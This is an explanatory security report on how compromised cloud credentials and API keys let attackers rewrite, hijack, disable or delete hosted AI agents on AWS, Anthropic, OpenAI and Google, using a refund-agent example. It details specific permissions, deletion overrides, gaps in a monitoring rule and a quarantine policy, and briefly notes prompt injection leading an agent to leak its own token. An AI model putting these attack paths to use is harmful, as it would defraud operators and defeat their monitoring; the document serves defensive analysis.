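# Compromised cloud credentials and leaked API keys as a route to hijacking or deleting AI agents

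## What an agent in a cloud account consists of, and which credentials reach it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a request by repeatedly choosing a tool and reading the result until it can answer. A tool is any function, service or program that the agent can call to read data or to act. Running an agent for many users takes servers, storage and access controls, which companies often rent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched Bedrock Agents for this in November 2023. According to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service, now called "Classic", closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing agents still run, and AWS recommends a successor, AgentCore. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google also offer hosted agents.

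The customer of such a service owns mostly a set of stored settings, called the agent definition. Anthropic, in *Define your agent*, calls an agent a "reusable, versioned configuration", and Google, in *Building managed agents*, lets customers save a configuration and invoke it by its ID. Settings in a cloud account are only as safe as the account's access controls, which cloud providers call identity and access management (IAM). Someone with the right key or token can rewrite or delete an agent with an ordinary administrative request, without manipulating the model.

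### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop hosts a customer-service agent and its order database on AWS. The agent looks up orders and issues refunds through a single cloud function, a short program that AWS runs on request. The function reads the database and sends refund requests to an outside payment company.

The definition refers to the agent's model by name. The model itself stays with its provider, and no credential in the shop's account can alter it. The same definition contains the agent's instructions, which tell it to be polite, refund only orders less than 30 days old, and pass anything above $200 to a member of staff. In the older service, the customer can also edit the prompt templates for four stages of the agent's work, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*.

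A tool's description and its code are stored separately. The agent's definition describes the refund function and the parameters it needs, while the code is a separate resource in Lambda, AWS's service for cloud functions, with its own permissions. Someone who is allowed to edit the function but not the agent can still change what a refund does. AgentCore also adds "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the agent fetches from a storage bucket or code repository when it runs. AWS states in *Security and access controls* that it treats the content of skills as trusted and does not inspect it, so anyone who can write to the bucket or repository can in effect write part of the agent.

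Memory is what the agent keeps between conversations, such as a customer's preference for store credit. It has its own store, which AWS creates automatically unless the AWS customer specifies otherwise. AWS's *AgentCore harness* describes the runtime as a small isolated virtual machine for each session. The machine expires, but memories and files can outlast it. Tampering inside one session would normally end with that session, unless it affected something that persists.

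The last part is the agent identity, the cloud role under which the running agent acts. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The role is stored in IAM, and the definition contains only a pointer to it, which is a required setting in AWS's *create-harness*. One policy on the role controls which service may take it on, and another controls what that service may then do. In the older service, the refund function also needs its own policy allowing Bedrock to call it, according to AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents*.

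AWS saves each change to an AgentCore definition as a new version that nobody can alter, so the shop has a good copy to return to. Versioning does not delay a bad edit, though, because the default address for calling the agent automatically moves to the newest version, according to AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*.

### Permission to manage and permission to use

A management permission lets its holder create, change, publish or delete an agent definition. A use permission lets its holder send requests to the agent. AWS has separate permissions for calling, updating and deleting an AgentCore agent, and each action also requires a matching permission on the underlying runtime. The shop's website needs the use permission, while its developers, or the automated system that releases their work, need the management permissions.

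The running agent doesn't need to edit or delete itself. The platform loads the agent's definition and starts the session, and the agent then calls the model, uses its tools, consults its memory and writes logs. The sample role that AWS publishes for a running agent allows it to run models, fetch the software image, write logs, and use browser sessions, code sessions and memory. The role doesn't allow it to change or delete an agent, and the only things it can delete are entries in its own memory. A thief who stole the refund agent's identity under this sample role could not change the agent's instructions. The thief could still tamper with the agent's memory and run models at the shop's expense, since the role allows every foundation model in every region. AWS advises customers to narrow the role for production.

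Permission to use an agent also lets a caller change how it runs. Any caller who passes the login check gets the whole session, with every tool on it, and can substitute another model, other tools or other skills for a single call. AWS passes some extra model settings through unchecked, and warns that a caller who controls them can send the agent's signed request, including session credentials, to an address of the caller's choosing. None of this alters the agent's stored definition. But AWS leaves input filtering to the shop, and a shop that forwards its visitors' input unfiltered lets them do a good part of what a developer can do for the length of one call.

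### Kinds of credential

Permissions belong to an identity, and a caller uses a credential to prove that a request comes from that identity. With some credentials, the caller keeps a secret and uses it to compute a signature that the provider can check. Others are bearer tokens, which are sent with the request and work for anyone who holds them. Signing keeps the secret from being exposed if someone intercepts a request, but it gives no protection once a thief has the secret.

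Credential lifetimes vary by platform. AWS documents its lifetimes in *Temporary security credentials in IAM* and the *API keys reference*, and Anthropic documents its own in *Authentication* and *Workload Identity Federation*.

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | What proves possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived cloud access key | The cloud provider, for a user in the account | No expiry (AWS) | A signature made with the secret half of the key |
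| Temporary role credential | The provider's token service, on request | A few minutes to several hours (AWS) | A signature made with a temporary secret, plus a session token |
| Service-account token | The platform that hosts the service account, in exchange for a signed proof of identity | Minutes (Anthropic) | The token itself |
| Model provider's API key | The model provider | Three hours to no expiry (Anthropic); at most 12 hours for short-term Bedrock keys (AWS) | The key itself |
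| OAuth token | The outside service whose data or functions the agent wants | The issuer decides; a refresh token can obtain new ones | Usually the token itself |

Of these credentials, the long-lived access key is the oldest type and causes the most trouble if it leaks. It consists of an ID and a secret, and anyone who has both can do whatever its user is permitted to do. For a developer at the shop, that could include access to every agent in the account. AWS recommends temporary credentials instead, which a thief can use only until they expire. But someone who has stolen a user's long-lived key can keep requesting new temporary credentials for as long as the user is allowed to.

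A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. In Anthropic's arrangement, the program presents a signed token from a system the organisation already runs and receives an access token for the Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that a permanent secret one step earlier in the chain can undo the benefit.

API keys differ a good deal in what they reach. A personal key at Anthropic acts as its owner and stops working when the owner loses access to the organisation. The older "workspace" keys are not tied to a person and can keep working after whoever made them has left. Bedrock's API keys do not work for the operations of Bedrock Agents, so a thief with one could run models on the shop's bill (if the key's permissions allow it) but could not edit such an agent or send it a message. A report of a leaked "AI key" therefore does not always mean that an agent was exposed.

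OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* distinguishes between grants that a user consents to, such as letting an agent read their calendar, and grants between machines with no user present.

### Control of the agent, or its keys without it

One way to hijack the refund agent is to steal a credential that administers it, such as a developer's access key, and rewrite the agent's instructions so that it pays whoever asks. The thief never sees or needs the payment company's key, because the function supplies it.

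On the other route, the thief takes a credential that the agent or its function holds. With the payment company's key, which is a tool credential, the thief can issue refunds directly, even if the agent is not running. The agent's 30-day rule and $200 limit would not stop the thief, since they exist only in its instructions, and its logs would show nothing unusual. Shutting the agent down would not help either; the shop would have to cancel the key at the payment company. Much therefore depends on where tool credentials are stored. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* describes a separate store intended to keep long-term secrets out of the agent's direct reach. Both routes bypass the model. The security company XM Cyber similarly sums up its work on Bedrock in The Hacker News by saying that the targets are the permissions, configurations and integrations around the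 model.

A caller with very little authority can also use the agent's. This is called the confused deputy problem, and it is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which was also in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate.

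The refund agent is in the same position. Its identity may call the refund function for any order in the shop, although a customer is only entitled to ask about their own. If a customer supplies someone else's order number and a convincing story, the function receives a request with the agent's identity and issues the refund. One fix is to pass the customer's identity to the function so it can check whose order it is. AWS supports this when customers log in with a token from an identity provider, but not when the calling application signs requests with its own AWS credentials.

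Cloud services can also act as deputies for each other. AWS explains in *The confused deputy problem* that a policy allowing a service to make a request does not, by itself, check who configured the service to make it. The refund function's policy should name the shop's account and its particular agent as well as Bedrock. AWS recommends these conditions but does not require them.

An attacker can use these means to hijack, disable or delete the agent. Hijacking an agent means making it serve the attacker, either by changing its definition, its tools' code or its memory, or by using it without authority. Disabling it means stopping it from working while its definition still exists. For example, if an intruder withdrew the refund agent's right to call its model, the agent would fail at every request until someone restored the right. Deleting it means removing its definition, or something else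 that nobody can restore the agent without. Erasing the refund function would therefore count as deletion if it held the only copy of the source code, but would only disable the agent if the shop had another copy.

Prompt injection requires no credential: the attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a customer's message or a web page. But an attacker can still use it to steal one. Anthropic warns in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) that where the model's code runs next to the agent's credentials, an injected instruction could lead the model to read its own environment and leak a token.

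## What each credential permits: changing an agent's instructions and tools

Cloud providers document which permissions or keys a caller needs for each operation that changes an agent, so one can work out fairly exactly what a thief could do to the refund agent with a given credential. AWS divides these operations among many narrow permissions, so what the thief can change depends on which permissions the stolen credential carries. The hosted agent services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use broader permissions, and a thief with the key that an application uses to run an agent can often rewrite the agent too.

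### Rewriting a Bedrock agent

In the older Bedrock Agents service, the main operation for changing an agent is UpdateAgent. According to AWS's *UpdateAgent*, one request can replace the agent's instructions (40 to 4,000 characters), model, memory settings, prompt templates and role. It can also replace the agent's guardrail, a filter on what goes into and comes out of the model, and substitute a custom loop for the standard one that picks the agent's next step. A thief with this permission could remove the refund agent's 30-day rule and $200 limit. Giving the agent a more powerful role would be harder, because the thief would also need permission to pass that role to Bedrock.

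The request overwrites every field, so AWS's *Modify an agent* tells developers to resend the settings they want to keep. A thief who sent only new instructions and the three required fields (name, model and role) would presumably also remove the guardrail and memory settings. That would make the agent easier to manipulate, but the shop's staff would also be more likely to notice.

The new instructions would not reach the shop's customers yet. A Bedrock agent has a working draft, which developers edit, and numbered versions, which stay fixed. Applications call the agent through an alias, a stable name that points to the draft or a version. Suppose the shop's website calls an alias named "live", which points to version 7. After editing the draft, a developer sends a second request, PrepareAgent. AWS's *PrepareAgent* describes the result as a draft for internal testing, and a built-in test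 alias points to it. To reach the shop's customers, a thief would need a third step, pointing "live" to a version made from the tampered draft, which requires permission to update aliases.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, publishes a rule that detects this kind of tampering in an account's logs. *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* treats PrepareAgent as the step that makes a tampered configuration live. This is right for an application that calls the test alias, but not for one that calls its own alias. A small shop that connected its website during testing and never created a second alias would be exposed after two steps instead of three. On AgentCore, a single edit is enough if the shop uses the default address, which follows the newest version.

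The automated system that releases the shop's software probably has all three permissions, so stealing its credential would probably be enough. Elastic warns that such systems may call these operations at every release, and suggests exempting known ones if they cause too many false alarms. A thief using the release system's stolen credential would then be exempt too.

### Changing what the tools do

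Bedrock attaches tools to an agent in "action groups", which connect the agent to functions or outside services. Someone with permission to create or update action groups can add a tool or connect an existing one to a different function. XM Cyber's researcher, writing in The Hacker News, warns that an attacker could use this to alter databases or create user accounts under cover of the agent's normal work. A related permission allows someone to attach a "collaborator", a second agent that takes over part of the first one's work. Elastic lists this among the ways to tamper with an agent that people already trust. Like new instructions, these changes are made to the draft and reach the deployed agent only when its alias points to a version that contains them.

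An attacker who can update the code of the Lambda function behind a tool can change what the tool does without any of these permissions. An altered refund function could ignore an order's age or send some of the money to another account. The agent would still be at version 7, with the same instructions and tool description, and the model would call the function as before. The change would take effect at the next refund, without the attacker having to prepare a draft or move an alias, unless the shop had tied the agent to a fixed version of the function.

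The new code would also run with the same access as the old code. In the shop's case, this includes the payment company's key, so a thief whose credential gives no access to the agent could still obtain the most valuable secret the agent depends on. Elastic's rule would not detect the edit because it covers eight operations on agents, action groups, collaborators and aliases, but none on functions. The accompanying guide tells investigators to check the functions, but only after something else has triggered an alert.

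XM Cyber describes a variant in which the attacker publishes a malicious "layer", a package of shared code that Lambda functions can load. A function's settings specify the exact version of each layer it uses, so publishing a new version should not be enough. Someone would also have to change the settings to load it.

### Shared workflows and prompts

XM Cyber's March 2026 mapping lists eight routes, each starting from a permission in the customer's AWS account. One is to change the agent directly, and another is to change its functions. Two more go through components that several agents or applications may share.

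Bedrock Flows lets a company lay out a task as a fixed sequence of steps. An attacker with permission to update a flow can add a step that copies the data passing through the flow to a location they control, while the application keeps working normally. They can also alter the steps that enforce business rules, or replace the flow's encryption key with their own.

Suppose the shop moved its $200 limit from the agent's instructions into a flow, where a condition step sends every larger refund to a member of staff. The limit would be safer from customers, who can't change a condition step by persuading the agent, but a thief with permission to update the flow could remove the condition as easily as a line of instructions.

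The other shared component is the prompt template. Bedrock lets a company store templates centrally for many applications to share, and the UpdatePrompt permission alone is enough to edit them. XM Cyber points out that an edit does not trigger a redeployment of any application, so ordinary application monitoring is less likely to detect it. According to the article, every agent or flow that calls the template falls under the attacker's control at once. That seems too strong for callers that specify a fixed version of the template, since they should keep receiving the old text.

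Some of the remaining routes let an attacker divert or erase the logs of model calls and weaken or remove the filters around a model. Two more target knowledge bases, the document collections that an agent searches. An attacker who can retrieve and decrypt a stored secret could steal the credentials Bedrock uses to connect to a service such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. XM Cyber suggests that the attacker could then use these credentials to reach the company's central directory of users.

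XM Cyber calls the eight routes "validated", but its article describes no tests. AWS's documentation confirms that the main operations the article names exist and that UpdateAgent makes the changes the article describes. The article is less reliable about how little access an attacker needs. It describes each route as starting from a "low-level permission", but permission to update an agent is a management permission, which the shop's website doesn't need. The article also omits the preparation and alias steps for agents. Flows have similar steps, with separate AWS operations for preparing a flow and updating its alias.

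### What a Bedrock API key reaches

The rule that bars Bedrock API keys from older-type agents also stops them from editing prompts, flows, action groups, aliases and knowledge bases, because AWS groups these under the same family of operations. The keys cannot change a Lambda function either, since AWS limits them to Bedrock itself. A thief who held only a Bedrock API key could not use any of the four routes to the agent's instructions and tools.

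The key can do more than call models. An engineer at the cloud-security company Prowler used one to delete a guardrail in a test account, and Prowler concluded in *Bedrock's New API Keys* that a key carries the other Bedrock permissions of the user behind it. A thief could therefore influence agents indirectly. If the refund agent relies on a guardrail to block abusive requests, someone with an API key might be able to loosen the guardrail without any permission over the agent. Whether the change would affect the agent depends partly on which version of the guardrail its definition specifies.

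Often, nobody at the company knowingly created the user behind the key. When a customer makes a long-term key in the Bedrock console, AWS automatically creates a new IAM user whose name begins with "BedrockAPIKey-" and gives it a ready-made policy, according to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys*. The user starts with no password and no ordinary access key. In the IAM console, a customer can instead attach the API key to an existing user, and the key then has that user's Bedrock permissions.

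The ready-made policy is called AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess. The cloud-security company Wiz found that it contained over half of all Bedrock permissions. Wiz argues in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* that, for most purposes, such a key only needs to call models and perhaps view some settings. The current version, dated April 2026 in AWS's *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess* (2025), allows the user to run models, create and change guardrails, start jobs that customise models, and look up the account's roles and parts of its network. It also allows every Bedrock operation whose name begins with "Get" or "List", including those that read agents, prompts and flows. It does not allow the user to update an agent, send a message to one, or edit a prompt or a flow, and it grants no permissions for AgentCore.

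The policy would let this user read the refund agent's instructions, but the API key doesn't allow it because the key cannot call agent operations. This restriction applies to the key, not the user, so if someone adds an ordinary access key to the same user, requests signed with that key can use every permission in the policy. Elastic states in *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* that no legitimate workflow does this, and treats any such addition as suspicious.

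The added access key also keeps working after the usual clean-up. AWS stores a long-term Bedrock API key as a "service-specific credential", which is separate from an access key even when both belong to one user. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes operations that deactivate, reset or delete the service-specific credential, but none of them affects the access key. An intruder who had added an access key or given the user a console password could therefore keep using it after the company had closed the incident.

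Elastic describes the addition as both a way to gain privileges and a way to keep access, but the second description fits better. A thief with only the Bedrock API key cannot create an access key, since the API key does not work for IAM operations and the policy's only IAM permission is to list roles. The intruder must already hold another credential that can create access keys, and anyone with such a credential probably has more direct ways to reach an agent. The advantage of using the automatically created user is that the intruder's access is harder to notice. *bedrock keys security*, the page of a software tool for finding and removing these users, notes that they accumulate over time. It also calls the user's rights "Bedrock admin", which goes further than the policy's text supports.

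However, customers can change the user's permissions after generating the key, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. Prowler warns that a developer who gets tired of permission errors might replace the limited policy with one that allows everything in Bedrock. The API key still could not edit an agent, but an access key for the same user could then rewrite any older-type agent in the account.

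Short-term keys have no such user and instead inherit the permissions of whoever generates them. Even when an administrator generates the key, this kind of bearer token cannot access the account's storage or IAM roles. Prowler acknowledges this limit but overstates the key's power by calling it a "temporary admin token".

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

AWS lets the shop give its website permission to call the agent but not to edit it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document less separation between permission to call an agent and permission to edit it.

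Anthropic's examples use the same ordinary API key to create, update and archive agents and to start sessions with them. If the shop moved its refund agent to Anthropic and followed these examples, anyone with the key from its web server could also rewrite the agent's instructions and add tools, including those it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

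Each change to an Anthropic agent creates a new version, and the customer can list the full history. A developer can specify which version an update should replace, and the update then fails if someone else has changed the agent since. Anthropic says this check is optional, so it keeps colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's changes but does not stop a thief, who can omit it. Sessions already running keep the version they started with. The developer guide *Managed Agents* explains that new sessions use the latest version unless the application specifies one. A thief's edit would therefore reach new sessions by default, but not those the application had pinned to an earlier version.

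Pinning doesn't stop the thief from starting sessions of their own. A session can override the agent's model, instructions, tools and skills without changing the stored agent, so a thief can work in the agent's environment without any of its rules, and the version history won't record the overrides. Such a session is valuable to the thief because it can use the stored credentials.

Anthropic stores agents' credentials for outside services in "vaults". Each vault holds up to 20 credentials and usually belongs to one end user of the customer's product. An application names a vault when it starts a session, and Anthropic supplies the right token when the agent connects to an outside service. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that vaults are open to "anyone with an API key for the same workspace", a workspace being a subdivision of the customer's account. The documentation's examples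 use the ordinary API key to create vaults and attach them to sessions. Anthropic's *Vaults* also includes operations for listing vaults, so a thief would not have to guess their names. If a thousand people had connected their Slack accounts to a product, a thief with one leaked key for the workspace could use an agent to act in all of those accounts.

The warning is about using the credentials, not reading them. Anthropic never returns a secret once a customer has stored it. Each MCP credential is also bound to one server address that can't be changed, so a thief can't have the token sent to their own server. For secrets that command-line programs need, *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that Anthropic puts only a placeholder in the agent's sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent runs code, and that the customer registers the domains the secret may reach. A thief can therefore make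 an agent read someone's Slack messages while the workspace key works, but can't obtain a Slack token that would keep working afterwards. The thief can also replace a stored secret with a different one.

OpenAI's Agents API has a similar structure, with finer permissions in some places. A saved agent belongs to a project, and OpenAI's *Agents* documents operations to create, update and delete it. The customer can restrict a key to certain permissions. But according to OpenAI's quickstart guide, an application that only runs sessions needs the read and write permissions for agents, as well as one for calling models. If the write permission also covers edits to saved agents, as its name suggests, a key that can run the refund agent can also rewrite it. An agent that could read the key might be able to edit itself, and OpenAI tells developers to keep the key outside the agent's sandbox.

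OpenAI's saved agents have thirteen fields, including the time of the last update but no version number. A shop therefore can't pin to a version, and would need its own copy of the old instructions to undo a bad edit. It could avoid saved agents by having its application supply the model, instructions and tools with each session, as the examples in OpenAI's *Agents API* do. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* promotes this as creating an agent in a single call. The instructions are then in the shop's own code, which someone with only the API key can't reach. However, a thief with the key can use the same feature to run sessions with any instructions they like.

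OpenAI separates vaults from agents more clearly than Anthropic does. A restricted key needs one permission to list and retrieve vaults and another to create, change or delete them, and neither returns the secrets, according to OpenAI. A key limited to running sessions could not list the project's vaults. But OpenAI names no permission for attaching a vault to a session, so a thief who learned a vault's ID from the shop's code or logs might still be able to use the secrets in it. Those secrets go only to approved addresses, as at Anthropic.

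On Google Cloud, a developer needs either the administrator role for the AI platform or the ordinary user role to create, update or delete an agent, according to Google's *Create and manage agents*. A company that grants the user role so that people can work with models may not realise that the role also lets them rewrite agents. Google's examples authenticate with an access token from a signed-in account instead of an API key, so an attacker would target the account or its token.

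An update at Google changes the chosen fields of the stored agent in place. Google describes no versioning for agents, although a customer can pin an agent to a fixed version of a skill from Google's registry. Skills in the customer's storage bucket lack this protection. Google mounts the folder without checking its contents, so, as with AgentCore, anyone who can write to the bucket can change the agent's skills.

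Google's protection for tool credentials is the weakest of the three in one respect, because its example of an MCP tool stores the optional bearer token for the outside server in the agent's own settings, next to the server's address. Someone who can update the agent could change that address. Google also documents a request that retrieves an agent's complete configuration. If the response includes the token, anyone with permission to read the agent can copy it, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults are built to prevent.

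### The credentials compared

The table shows what each credential permits by itself. The AWS rows apply to the older Bedrock service, not AgentCore, where callers can also replace an agent's tools for a single call. "Use only" means the thief can make an agent act with a stored credential but cannot see the secret.

| Credential | Use the agent | Change its instructions | Change its tools | Reach stored tool credentials |
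|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS credential with permission to call the agent | Yes | No | No | Use only, through the agent's existing tools |
| AWS credential with permission to update, prepare and repoint the agent | Only with permission to call it as well | Yes | Yes, with permission over action groups | Use only, by changing what the agent does for its callers |
| AWS credential with permission to update the function's code | No | No | Yes, by changing what an existing tool does | Yes, any that the function can read |
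| Bedrock API key | No | No | No | No |
| Access key added to the user behind a Bedrock API key (standard policy) | No | No, but can read them | No | No |
| Anthropic API key for the agent's workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use only |
| OpenAI API key with permission to run sessions | Yes | Probably | Probably | Use only, if the thief can attach the vault |
| Google Cloud access token with the user role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use, and possibly read |
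| The payment company's key | No | No | No | The thief already has it |

For the refund agent on AWS, the permission in the third row, to update the function's code, is arguably the most damaging. A thief who has it can redirect refunds and take the payment company's key, and neither action would appear in the agent's version history. A developer's access key that covers both the agent and the function would be worse, but the shop might spot a change to the agent. The credential on the shop's website is much less dangerous if it only permits calling the agent. Someone who steals it can try to talk the agent into a refund, as any customer can, but the agent still has its instructions.

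On Anthropic's service, the equivalent website key would be far more useful to a thief. If the shop stored the payment company's token in a vault and pinned its own sessions to a good version of the agent, the thief could still start a separate session with the vault attached, leave out the 30-day rule and the $200 limit, and tell the agent to issue refunds. Cancelling the workspace key would shut the thief out of the vault. The thief would not have seen the payment company's token, so the shop would not need to replace it for that reason. On AWS, a thief who had edited the function could have copied the payment key, so the shop would have to replace that too.

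These descriptions assume that each credential carries exactly the permissions listed in the table. Documentation cannot show how companies actually configure their accounts. To get past an error message, a developer might once have given the shop website's role every Bedrock permission, and its credential would then belong in the second row, not the first. If the refund function checks the age and size of each refund in its own code, a thief would gain very little by rewriting the agent's instructions.

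## What each credential permits: disabling or deleting an agent

A thief with little to gain from rewriting the refund agent can still take it out of service, most directly by deleting it. A thief without permission to delete the agent may be able to remove something it depends on or use up the shop's allowance of model calls. A security measure can also disable the agent, because AWS blocks users whose keys it finds in public.

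### Deletion and archiving

According to AWS's *DeleteAgent*, the older Bedrock service refuses by default to delete an agent that is in use. The caller can override this by setting skipResourceInUseCheck in the delete request, and AWS mentions no extra permission for doing so. The check can therefore keep a developer from deleting a live agent by accident, but it can't stop a thief who has permission to delete agents.

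A thief can also delete an agent's fixed versions. AWS's *Delete a version of an agent in Amazon Bedrock* describes a separate request for this, with the same override. Someone using the console must type "delete" to confirm, but a program doesn't have to. A thief could leave the refund agent in place and delete only version 7, which would presumably break the website's "live" alias and remove the best copy to restore from.

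According to AWS's *DeleteHarness*, deleting an agent on AgentCore also deletes the memory that AWS manages for it, unless the caller asks to keep it. AWS sends back the deleted agent's settings, including its instructions and tools. A thief who deleted the shop's agent would therefore have a copy of the definition that the shop had lost, and could try to sell it back.

On Anthropic's platform, the thief can archive the agent, which makes it permanently read-only. Existing sessions continue, but the application can't start new ones. Archiving doesn't delete the agent's definition, so the shop can copy it into a new agent.

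OpenAI has an operation to delete a saved agent but none to archive one. Each session copies the saved agent's settings when it starts and doesn't receive later updates, so running sessions would probably survive the agent's deletion.

Google Cloud's API calls a hosted agent a "reasoning engine". According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference, a request to delete one fails while the agent still has "child resources", unless the caller sets a "force" parameter that deletes those too. Google's *Agent Platform API* lists sessions and memories among the resources under an agent, so one forced request could apparently delete the agent and everything it had stored about customers. Microsoft's *Delete an agent* describes a similar parameter for agents hosted on the company's Foundry agent platform.

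| Service | Agent definition | If the agent is in use | What else the caller can delete with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Agents (older) | Erased | AWS refuses, unless the caller overrides the check | Not specified |
| AgentCore | Erased | Not specified | Managed memory (the default) |
| Anthropic | Archived permanently | Existing sessions continue | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Erased | Running sessions probably continue | Not specified |
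| Google Cloud | Erased | Google refuses if child resources remain, unless the caller forces deletion | Child resources |
| Microsoft Foundry (hosted agents) | Erased | Microsoft refuses if sessions are active, unless the caller forces deletion | Versions and sessions |

A thief can also delete individual conversations. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session permanently removes its record, its sandbox and any files the agent produced there. The caller must interrupt a running session before deleting it. A thief who had run sessions with a stolen workspace key could delete them afterwards, removing the most direct evidence of what the agent had done.

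### Removing what the agent depends on

AWS's in-use check covers the refund agent but not its function, so it would not stop someone with permission to delete the function. The agent would then keep answering customers, but every refund would fail. Deleting the agent's role would stop the agent altogether. The shop could recreate the function and the role if it had kept copies.

Losing an encryption key can be worse, because if the shop encrypted the agent's stored data with that key, nobody can read the data or any backups that use the same key. AWS imposes a waiting period before it deletes a key, so the shop would have some time to notice and cancel the deletion. An agent that answers from a knowledge base also depends on the documents in it, which the shop can reload if it has kept the originals.

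Stored credentials are harder to replace. Deleting a vault at OpenAI removes every credential in it, although the tokens stay valid at the outside services. Anthropic has operations to archive or delete whole vaults and single credentials. Neither company returns stored secrets, so a product's owner can't back up the tokens from the vault. Suppose again that a thousand people had connected their Slack accounts to a product. If the vault were deleted and the owner had kept no copies of the tokens elsewhere, all thousand people would have to reconnect their accounts.

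Under AWS's sample role, a thief with only the agent's own identity could empty an AgentCore agent's memory one record at a time. The role lets a running agent delete entries in its own memory, and AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord* describes such a deletion as permanent. Deleting the whole store takes a separate operation, AWS's *DeleteMemory*, which the role does not allow.

A thief may also be able to stop an agent by changing an account setting. Anthropic lets customers restrict an agent's model to running in one region, such as the United States. If someone removes that region from the workspace's permitted list, the agent can't start new sessions and running sessions can't take further turns. This would interrupt the shop's customers whom archiving wouldn't affect, but the shop could presumably undo it by restoring the setting.

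### Using up the rate limit or budget

A thief who can only send requests can still crowd out the shop's customers. Suppose the shop's account is limited to 600 model calls a minute. The agent needs six calls to handle a refund, and 40 customers ask for one in a busy minute, so the shop makes 240 calls. If a thief adds 1,200 calls in that minute, the provider receives 1,440 and accepts 600, or about 42%.

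If the provider accepts calls at random, the chance that all six calls for one refund succeed is (600/1,440)⁶, or about 0.5%. Allowing three attempts at each call would raise this to about 27%, ignoring the extra traffic from retries. An agent is more vulnerable to rejected calls than a program that makes a single call, because a rejection at any step can make the whole task fail.

A slower thief could use up the budget without causing any errors at first. Suppose each call costs half a cent and the agent makes 36,000 calls a day. The shop spends $180 a day, or $5,400 in a 30-day month, and has a hard monthly limit of $8,000. After ten days, a thief starts making 200 calls a minute, which costs $1,440 a day. Total traffic peaks at 440 calls a minute, below the rate limit, so customers notice nothing. But the remaining $6,200 lasts less than four days. The agent then stops for the rest of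 the month unless the shop raises its limit. If it does, the thief can spend the extra money too.

The thief could cause an outage without any permission over the agent by using up the allowance it relies on to run models. Even a Bedrock API key would be enough if the key and the agent draw on the same allowance. The thief could also cause an outage unintentionally, just by running models for free on the shop's account.

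Anthropic lets a customer set a budget for a single session. Work pauses when the session reaches its budget and resumes if the customer raises or removes it. This limits spending in one runaway session, but a thief with the workspace key could start other sessions without a budget.

### Quarantine and revocation

AWS uses a GitHub programme that finds secrets in public code repositories. According to Wiz, the programme has covered long-term Bedrock API keys since August 1, 2025. When it finds one, AWS attaches a "quarantine" policy to the IAM user behind the key, opens a support case and emails the account's root address.

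The version of the policy that AWS edited on March 16, 2026 blocks many operations, including calling models, reading files in storage, creating access keys, changing a function's code, deleting roles and scheduling the deletion of encryption keys. It does not list the operations for calling, updating or deleting a Bedrock agent, for deleting a function, or for anything in AgentCore. The security company Sysdig notes that AWS added about 29 operations in October 2024, but that the policy still restricts only a limited set.

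The gap matters little for a leaked Bedrock API key, which could never delete an agent. But AWS applies the same policy to ordinary access keys it finds on GitHub. If a developer at the shop published an access key with broad permissions, a thief could apparently still use it to delete the refund agent after the quarantine. The thief might not be able to rewrite the agent, because an update must name the agent's role and the policy stops the user from passing roles to services.

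AWS says the quarantine policy limits fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources". The refund agent should keep working, since it runs under its own role. But the shop could instead have built the agent itself, on its own server, and called the model with a Bedrock API key. If that key leaked, the quarantine would stop the agent at its next model call. A second key for the same user wouldn't help, because the policy applies to the user. Anyone who held the key could also cause the outage deliberately by publishing it.

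The shop faces the same problem when it blocks a stolen key. If it deactivates or resets a long-term Bedrock key, the programs that use the key stop working until the shop restores or replaces it. For a stolen short-term key, AWS suggests a policy that rejects every request from sessions that began before a chosen time. Other programs using the same role would then fail too if their sessions began before that time, until they obtained new ones.

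### Recovery

The refund agent's definition is a small set of settings, so the shop can rebuild it quickly from a copy that the thief couldn't reach. Version history helps after a bad edit, but it is a poor backup on the older Bedrock service, where the thief may be able to delete the versions.

A better copy is a file in a code repository that a tool uses to create the agent. Anthropic's command-line tool works this way and records the agent's ID in a second file so that the next run updates the same agent. If a thief archived the agent, nobody could update it, and the shop would presumably have to clear the recorded ID before the tool could create a replacement. The shop would also need to give its website the new ID. On AWS, if the refund function's policy names the old agent, as AWS recommends, the function would reject the replacement until the shop changed the policy.

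The closure of the older Bedrock service to new customers can also make rebuilding harder. AWS lets an account create these agents only if it has used the service in the past 12 months, and grants no exceptions. After a serious break-in, a company might prefer to rebuild in a new account that the intruder has never touched. Its saved templates for older-type agents would not work there, so it would have to move to AgentCore during the emergency.

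The files also don't contain the memories and conversations the agent has accumulated. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that customers can export and roll back to an earlier version, with a log of every change. Rolling back would undo tampering, but if a thief deleted the whole memory store, the shop would probably need an export it had made earlier. Losing a memory such as a customer's preference for store credit is a nuisance, but losing the conversations could be more serious, because they show what the agent promised and who asked for each refund. The payment company's records would show only the payments.

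### A comparable attack on cloud data

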